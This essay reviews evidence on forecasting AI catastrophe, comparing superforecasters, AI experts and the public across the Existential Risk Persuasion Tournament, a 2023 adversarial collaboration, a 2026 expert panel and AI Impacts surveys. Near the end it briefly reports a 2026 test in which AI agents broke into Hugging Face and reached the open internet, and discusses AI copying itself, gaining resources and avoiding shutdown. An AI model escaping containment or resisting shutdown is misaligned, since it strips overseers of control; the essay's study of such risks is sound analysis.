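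### Forecasters against intelligence analysts

The popular claim that skilled amateurs beat professionals also comes from the Good Judgment Project. In November 2013, David Ignatius of the Washington Post wrote that the project's top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read secret material.

Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues seemed to confirm this when they compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with the intelligence agencies' own **prediction market**. Analysts in that market bought and sold bets on future events, and the price of a bet served as a probability. On 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

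*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, 2022) explained why this doesn't show that the forecasters knew better than the analysts. The winning method used a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 100%. The analysts' forecasts came only from a market with few trades. When the project's forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the simple average of their forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' forecasts. Much of the 34.7% may therefore have come from the formula.

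One reader of the review also pointed out that the forecasters in the comparison were mostly ordinary participants, with only a few dozen superforecasters among thousands. Another, Christian Ruhl, doubted that the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. An analyst who studies the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been betting on the price of the rouble. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, stand by the 34.7% figure for their methods but concede that there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

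Intelligence analysts forecast well when they write about their own subjects. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, took 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports and converted words such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts were very well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence.

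Leech and Yagudin searched for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts, and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one unpublished study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. Leech and Yagudin suspected that knowledge would help more in a technical subject such as machine learning, but gave only a 40% chance that organisers should switch from generalists to AI researchers who enjoy forecasting.

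### Experts and the public on COVID-19

A pandemic is more like AI than an election is, because its course depends on both technical facts and people's behaviour. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults to predict how COVID-19 would develop by the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). They looked separately at the quarter of laypeople who were best with numbers.

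| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | All laypeople's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts did better on every question, and far better on how many people the virus would infect and how many of those it would kill, where knowledge of disease helps most. Their advantage was smaller on total deaths, which also depended on what the government and the public did over the next eight months. The experts' median was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the laypeople's by a factor of 3.8.

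Even that comparison makes the laypeople look better informed than they were. Their typical guess for infections was about 25 times too low, and their typical guess for the death rate was more than three times too high. These errors partly cancel when the two numbers are multiplied to estimate deaths, so a person can give a passable estimate while being badly wrong about how the disease works.

The experts were also overconfident. Recchia and colleagues asked experts and laypeople for a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the question, only 36–57% of the experts' ranges contained it, compared with 8–20% of the laypeople's. "Expert" had a broad meaning here, since the researchers recruited people through social media and found many more statisticians and modellers than epidemiologists.

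Expertise appears to matter less among people who choose to make forecasts regularly. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two earlier projects that compared human forecasters with mathematical models of COVID-19, one in Germany and Poland and the other in the UK. The humans tended to predict cases better than the models did, but their combined forecasts of deaths were worse than the models'. The results held when the researchers counted only self-described experts.

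### The 2022 tournament

The most direct test for AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

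Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

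The equal scores may understate how much knowledge improves forecasts, because the participants spent months arguing with one another. If an AI expert explained to a superforecaster why language models were improving so fast, and he raised his forecast, her knowledge improved his score.

Neither group's members could beat two simple rules, however. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other that the current trend will continue. This is consistent with a review that Kahneman and Klein cite of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. Formulas did better than professionals in 63 of the studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in only 8. When the cues only weakly predict the outcome, a formula has the advantage of applying them the same way every time.

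The rules also did well because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will score very well on such questions. It would keep scoring well until a catastrophe happened, so its record is no reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely.

Combining the forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not more accurate than assuming that trends continue.

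### Where the AI experts did better

The groups nearly tied across all 38 questions but differed on those about AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
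|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% has a score of 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get.

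The last column gives the likelihood ratio for each result, which measures how strongly it favours the experts. The four results are not independent, because they all followed from the same surprise, which was how quickly language models improved after 2022. Forecasters would have done well or badly on all four questions together, depending on whether they saw that coming. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The evidence is worth much less than 65 to 1, and perhaps little more than the 2 to 4 that a single question provides.

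The climate questions suggest another reason for caution, because the experts again predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this time their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

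Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in whatever technology they study. If so, the AI experts did better in 2022 partly because their field happened to be about to advance quickly. Or they may have seen real signs of what was coming, as people working with language models at the time could have. Too few of the tournament's questions have resolved to distinguish between these explanations.

### Forecasts for 2025

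A later survey provides a little more evidence, because it covered many different measures and its respondents follow AI closely. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. The research organisation Epoch AI then compared the forecasts with what happened.

Of the 421 respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. They had found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were unusually worried. Three-quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction.

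| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
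| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters overestimated software repair and public concern, underestimated cybersecurity and revenue, and were almost exactly right on two of the benchmarks. Because they erred in both directions, their record counts somewhat against the idea that AI experts are just enthusiasts who were lucky in 2022.

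They also judged their own uncertainty better than the COVID-19 experts did. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did.

Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. People who answered later could take that into account, which made their task easier. A bigger problem is that nobody asked superforecasters or the public the same questions. People with some knowledge of AI forecast the benchmarks quite well, but we don't know whether their knowledge was the reason. A sensible outsider who extended the trend might have done equally well.

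Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 with forecasters who expected this later. Those who expected it later scored slightly higher on the benchmark forecasts, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Biology and the choice of expert

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. OpenAI rated a model high if it gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wanted to make a weapon of this kind. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give beginners that much help.

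People with more relevant knowledge made the same mistake. Epoch AI describes a 2025 study in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help. This is apparently the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and biological risk from that year. The biologists presumably knew how hard it is to work with dangerous viruses, but the answer also depended on how quickly AI would learn to guide somebody through that work, and a biologist may know no more about this than anyone else. Few people have the knowledge of both AI and biology that such a forecast needs.

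The Institute now has a better way to study the value of expertise. Its *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects new forecasts every month from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so researchers will eventually be able to compare all three groups on the same questions.

### From progress to harm

None of these tests scored a forecast of harm done by AI. The resolved questions from the 2022 tournament were about energy technology, nuclear and biological weapons, and benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. OpenAI's ratings describe what a model could help somebody do, and a high rating doesn't mean anyone has done it.

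The next large set of answers from the tournament is due in 2030, and it will again be more informative about progress than about harm. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. Both groups gave very low probabilities to most of the catastrophes they considered possible by 2030, so if none of them happens, the two groups' scores on those questions will barely differ.

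An estimate of extinction risk combines at least two judgements. Suppose an AI researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within a decade and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone, which gives an overall risk of 10%. A superforecaster puts the same two chances at 10% and 2%, which gives 0.2%. The superforecaster then learns that experts have done better than people like him at predicting AI progress, so he adopts the researcher's 50% but keeps his own 2%. His estimate rises to 1%, a tenth of hers.

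The rest of the gap comes from their different estimates of the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the researcher has no better record on that question than he does. Even within the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. He might still move closer to the researcher's 20%, but only if her reasons persuaded him.

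## Why experts and superforecasters disagree about AI catastrophe

AI experts usually put the chance of an AI catastrophe several times higher than superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought people from both sides together to see whether argument would narrow the gap. It hardly did, but the second attempt showed fairly clearly what they disagree about.

### The 2022 tournament

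The first attempt was the 2022 tournament whose short-term forecasts the Institute has since scored. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, though some accounts reverse the two numbers.

Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described the four stages of the tournament in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

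1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each merged team looked at the forecasts of other teams and could revise one last time.

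Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing over five million words. The organisers rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A prize for accuracy gives forecasters little incentive on a question about 2100, since nobody will know the answer for decades. So participants also predicted what the others would forecast, which the organisers could check straight away.

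The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts in the AI and nuclear rows are specialists in those subjects.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7.1 |
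| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost the same | about 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would give higher estimates than superforecasters for every risk. The forecasts for natural causes suggest that they don't. The two groups agreed on the risk from asteroids, for which scientists have a long record of impacts to work from.

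The nuclear forecasts are harder to interpret. The gap between experts and superforecasters was 2.6 percentage points for AI and 0.4 for nuclear risk, but the ratio between their forecasts was nearly the same. So part of the disagreement seems to be about man-made dangers in general, possibly because people who think a danger could end humanity are more likely to make a career of studying it.

The groups disagreed much less about how capable AI would become. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. A typical superforecaster therefore expected people to live alongside advanced AI for forty years of this century but still put the chance of extinction at 0.38%.

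### Why the arguments persuaded so few people

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. This is odd if both groups were weighing evidence carefully. Experts can explain what superforecasters don't know, and superforecasters can point out mistakes in the experts' reasoning, so their estimates should end up closer together.

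Karger and colleagues think the disagreement is less odd if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when they run little risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

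The overestimate is the better evidence, because the worried participants were wrong about something the organisers could check. Their pattern of ordinary forecasts for the 2020s and alarming ones for later is much weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would forecast the same way. Neither finding explains why the sceptics didn't change their estimates.

Others blamed the tournament itself. In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments about extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who build robot arms. He doubted that participants could absorb the arguments in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he hadn't been ready to argue the case. He had spent so much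 time on the forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI as hype.

### The 2023 collaboration

The Institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with an **adversarial collaboration**, in which people who disagree work together to find what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for the project, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this group to put the risk above 10%, and began their search for its members with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that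 paid for the project.

The organisers picked people who strongly disagreed, so the gap between these groups is much wider than the gap between ordinary experts and superforecasters. The project is more useful for the reasons participants gave and how much they changed their estimates than for the size of that gap.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists from organisations including the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's positions.

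The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this more narrowly than most writers do, as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A collapse meant that fewer than a million people were alive or that the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year, so a bloodless takeover by AI wouldn't count.

| | Start | End |
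|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, highest forecast | 3% | 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, lowest forecast | 4% | 2.4% |

The sceptics as a group showed little sign of being persuaded by the other side. The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell. Not counting one who was correcting a typing error, five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

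In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six said governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians had begun to talk about regulation. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth now expected some of the bad outcomes to be AI takeovers that fell short of an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. So the news probably lowered the concerned group's estimates more than the sceptics did.

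### Whether they understood each other

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics listed much the same arguments for worrying about AI as the concerned group did, and the concerned group described the sceptics' case equally well.

The sceptics mainly argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that people would probably find ways to control AI. The concerned group argued that nobody knows how to align advanced AI and that companies have strong reasons to hurry. They also expected **instrumental convergence**, the tendency of intelligent systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off.

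Karger concluded that lack of engagement did not cause the disagreement, and he saw no evidence that people who had spent 1,000 hours on the project would have agreed. Rosenberg and colleagues more cautiously called their evidence moderate. Their caution seems right, since a person can summarise an argument without seeing why its supporters find it convincing. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them, and three of the eleven in the concerned group were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

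### Agreement about AI, disagreement about what follows

Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically important fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group gave it 88%.

This makes it possible to locate the disagreement roughly. Suppose AI can cause an existential catastrophe only if it becomes that powerful. Then

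P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

The last term is 0.12/90, or about 0.13%, for the sceptics and 20/88, or about 23%, for the concerned group. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the groups gave such similar answers about powerful AI that nearly all of the gap comes from what they expected to happen afterwards.

Some of the gap came from defining an existential catastrophe as one that hardly anyone survives. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32%, or 32 times the sceptics' median of 1%. For an existential catastrophe, it was about 170 times the sceptics'. Sceptics evidently thought it would be harder for AI to kill the survivors than to kill billions of people.

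The groups also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe without strong physical abilities, or expected that people would still be needed for many tasks.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were similar. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a steep fall in human well-being.

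Karger took this to mean that the groups disagreed largely about when AI would become dangerous. That is only partly true, because the thousand-year question covered many more outcomes as well as a longer period. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over the thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, over twenty times the sceptics' 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. So the sceptics must have expected most of the danger after 2100, or been thinking mainly of outcomes humanity would survive, or both.

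Many of the sceptics were still concerned about AI. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

### What would change their minds

A **crux** is a question whose answer would change what someone believes about a larger question. The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes that would have an answer by 2030, and the participants made forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each one, they estimated how likely the event in question was and how high they would consider the risk from AI if it happened.

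One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. According to Karger, the sceptics gave such a finding a chance of about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

Even so, the sceptics could not expect this crux to move them much. A consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If x is the sceptics' estimate after METR finds nothing, then

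0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

and x is about 0.09%. There was a 99% chance that their estimate would barely move and a 1% chance that it would rise tenfold.

The concerned group would be reassured if METR found none of these abilities by 2030, since AI would have advanced for years without showing them. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

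The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were progress in alignment research and a long war between major powers, which might start a race to build better AI. The sceptics wanted to see whether new lethal technologies appeared and whether AI systems tried to gain power in harmful ways. Economic growth and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether other people on their own side would change their minds.

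The sceptics said they distrusted theoretical arguments and would respond to demonstrations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of AI agents had worked together to reach the open internet, according to a Bloomberg article republished by the Greek news site Insider.gr. This is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023. But it doesn't show that an AI could survive on its own and resist being shut down. It would be worth asking the same eleven sceptics what they make of it.

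### Which explanations survived

Rosenberg and colleagues started with four possible explanations for the gap: people might not have engaged with each other's arguments, or they might have different expectations for 2030, different expectations for the longer run, or different views of how the world works in general. Karger thinks the evidence counts against the first two explanations and supports the last two.

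He may be too quick to dismiss expectations for 2030. Participants considered each crux separately, and nobody asked them how they would react if several surprising things happened together. A sceptic might be unmoved by one alarming test result but not by the same result alongside a new weapon and a failed attempt to shut a system down. There may also have been better cruxes that nobody thought of.

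The evidence for different worldviews comes mostly from what participants wrote. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. These are the rival reference classes from the debate over base rates, and participants didn't find a way to choose between them in eight weeks of discussion.

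The groups also differed in how far they trusted long chains of reasoning. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 60% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The overall probability is about 8%, but it rises to about 59% if each step has a 90% chance. Sceptics cited the number of steps as a reason for low estimates. Some of the concerned group replied that survival also requires many things to go right. People can describe the same future as a chain of failures or a chain of successes, so the number of steps doesn't favour either side without an estimate of how likely each step is.

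The journal *Risk Analysis* published an account of the project in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute collected newer forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The forecasts that don't assume either scenario come from an article on Insider.gr.

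| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The article reports that both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. That is right for the experts' 2100 estimate, but their 2030 estimate more than tripled.

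These forecasts are for the same event as the tournament's 12% and 2.13%. In 2022 the experts' estimate for 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and in 2026 it was only about twice as high. (The superforecasters' 0.38% was for extinction, so it can't be compared with their new 2.4%.)

The panels contained different people, so we can't conclude that the two sides have been converging. The median can fall from one panel to the next without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that on a panel of nine experts, five put the risk at 12% and four put it at 2%. The median is 12%. If a second panel has four people at 12% and five at 2%, its median is 2%.

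The real panels may differ in this way. The 2022 experts included AI researchers and people at think tanks who study threats to human survival. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents on the newer panel in late summer 2025, made up of 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Economists may well be less worried about AI than people who study threats to human survival. The superforecasters' median hardly changed between 2022 and 2026, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the experts' figure was lower.

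The 2022 participants also had months to discuss their forecasts, while panel members answer regular surveys. To show convergence, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question at different times. The Institute designed its panel to do this, so later surveys could provide that evidence.

Superforecasters do expect AI to cause serious harm. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. But superforecasters are less inclined than the experts to think that AI will kill over 800 million people. Some forecasters argued in their written explanations that smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything so large could happen.

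All of these forecasts predate the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July and the warnings from Anthropic researchers in September. They are the newest available, but may already understate how worried either group has become.

### The superforecasters' record

One reason to side with the superforecasters is that they have a proven record and most AI experts do not. But that record is mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, while a forecast made in 2022 about 2100 looks 78 years ahead. Tetlock and others have found that experts can beat simple base rates over as long as 25 years on some kinds of question, though their forecasts are much less accurate than over two years. This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the evidence is about experts rather than superforecasters.

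The tournament offered a more direct test of whether the best short-term forecasters mostly thought the risk was low, which would have been some reason to lower one's own estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute ranked participants by their accuracy on the questions answered by 2025, divided them into four groups, and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

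This result shows that the low estimates did not come disproportionately from the people who forecast best. It doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-term risks, because only 38 questions had answers, and luck can greatly affect anyone's score on so few. The participants were also a select group with similar scores, which makes any link between accuracy and risk estimates harder to detect. The superforecasters' record is still a reason to take their estimates seriously, but it doesn't justify ignoring the experts.

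### The surprise about AI progress

A common argument for the experts is that superforecasters underestimated AI. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median date for AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. Perhaps the superforecasters misjudged AI's danger just as badly.

But a superforecaster who is surprised by how early advanced AI arrives has to change only the date, not their view of how dangerous it is each year. As a rough calculation, suppose the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction is spread evenly over the 40 years between 2060, when they expected advanced AI, and 2100. If they adopted the experts' date of 2046, there would be 54 years of risk before 2100, and the total would rise to about 0.51%. If advanced AI had arrived in 2026, there would be 74 years, and the total would be 0.70%, still less than a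 quarter of the experts' 3%.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that fast progress makes each year more dangerous by giving governments and companies less time to prepare. Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that fast progress would have this effect. If the superforecasters' 2.4% roughly doubles when they assume rapid progress, it comes to about 5%, the same as the experts' overall estimate. Evidence that AI is advancing faster than superforecasters expected should therefore raise their estimates noticeably. It should also raise the experts' estimates, since they were surprised too. The experts gave 10% for a world of rapid progress, so they would still be about twice as worried as the superforecasters.

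### If humanity survives to 2100

Suppose that humanity reaches 2100 without going extinct. The superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 99.62% as far as AI is concerned, and the AI experts gave it 97%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters is

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

If humanity survived for 78 years, someone who thought the two forecasts equally credible in 2022 would then give the superforecasters' forecast a probability of about 50.7%, because the experts had also expected humanity to survive.

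If AI does not kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' 2022 forecast over the experts' by 0.9787/0.88, or about 1.11 to 1, which would raise a 50% credence in the superforecasters' forecast to about 53%. The 2026 panel's forecasts for 2030 will be even less informative if no such catastrophe happens by then, with a ratio of 0.999/0.997, or about 1.002 to 1, in favour of the superforecasters. A catastrophe by 2100 would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts' 2022 forecast by 12/2.13, or about 5.6 to 1, but it would come only after hundreds of millions of people had died.

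## How selection, interests and wording shape expert surveys

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than half the figure experts gave in its 2022 tournament, perhaps only because the panel had a different mix of people. No degree or licence makes someone an expert on AI catastrophe, so whoever runs a survey has to decide who counts. That decision, the wording of the question and people's reasons for replying can all change the answer.

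### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It defines an expert as anyone who has recently published in a leading AI journal or at a leading AI conference. Most of these people build or study AI systems, and few specialise in safety.

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, the group wrote to 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, or about 10%. After removing those it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Its main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

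The researchers' answers varied widely around that median. A quarter answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concluded from this spread that the field can't agree on anything.

The median rose from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% in 2024, but researchers' opinions changed much less than this doubling suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024 the share was 51%. People like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few of them change their minds.

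The 10% covers both human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she doesn't know how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. Based on their written comments, she thinks the share may be low.

### Builders, safety researchers and policy specialists

Safety researchers worry far more than other people who work on AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He received 111 responses. The table shows how strongly each group agreed with three of his statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

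| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The group of safety researchers was tiny, and most came from Field's own fellowship programme in Cambridge. All their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Across all groups, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, because a person can worry about a 2% chance of catastrophe and still think that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

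Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, and found that those who knew least were the least concerned. Instrumental convergence was one of these ideas, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which conflicts with the 37% who knew at least a little about it.) He concludes that explaining the basic ideas would help researchers take the risk seriously.

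That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration became familiar with the ideas without becoming much more worried.

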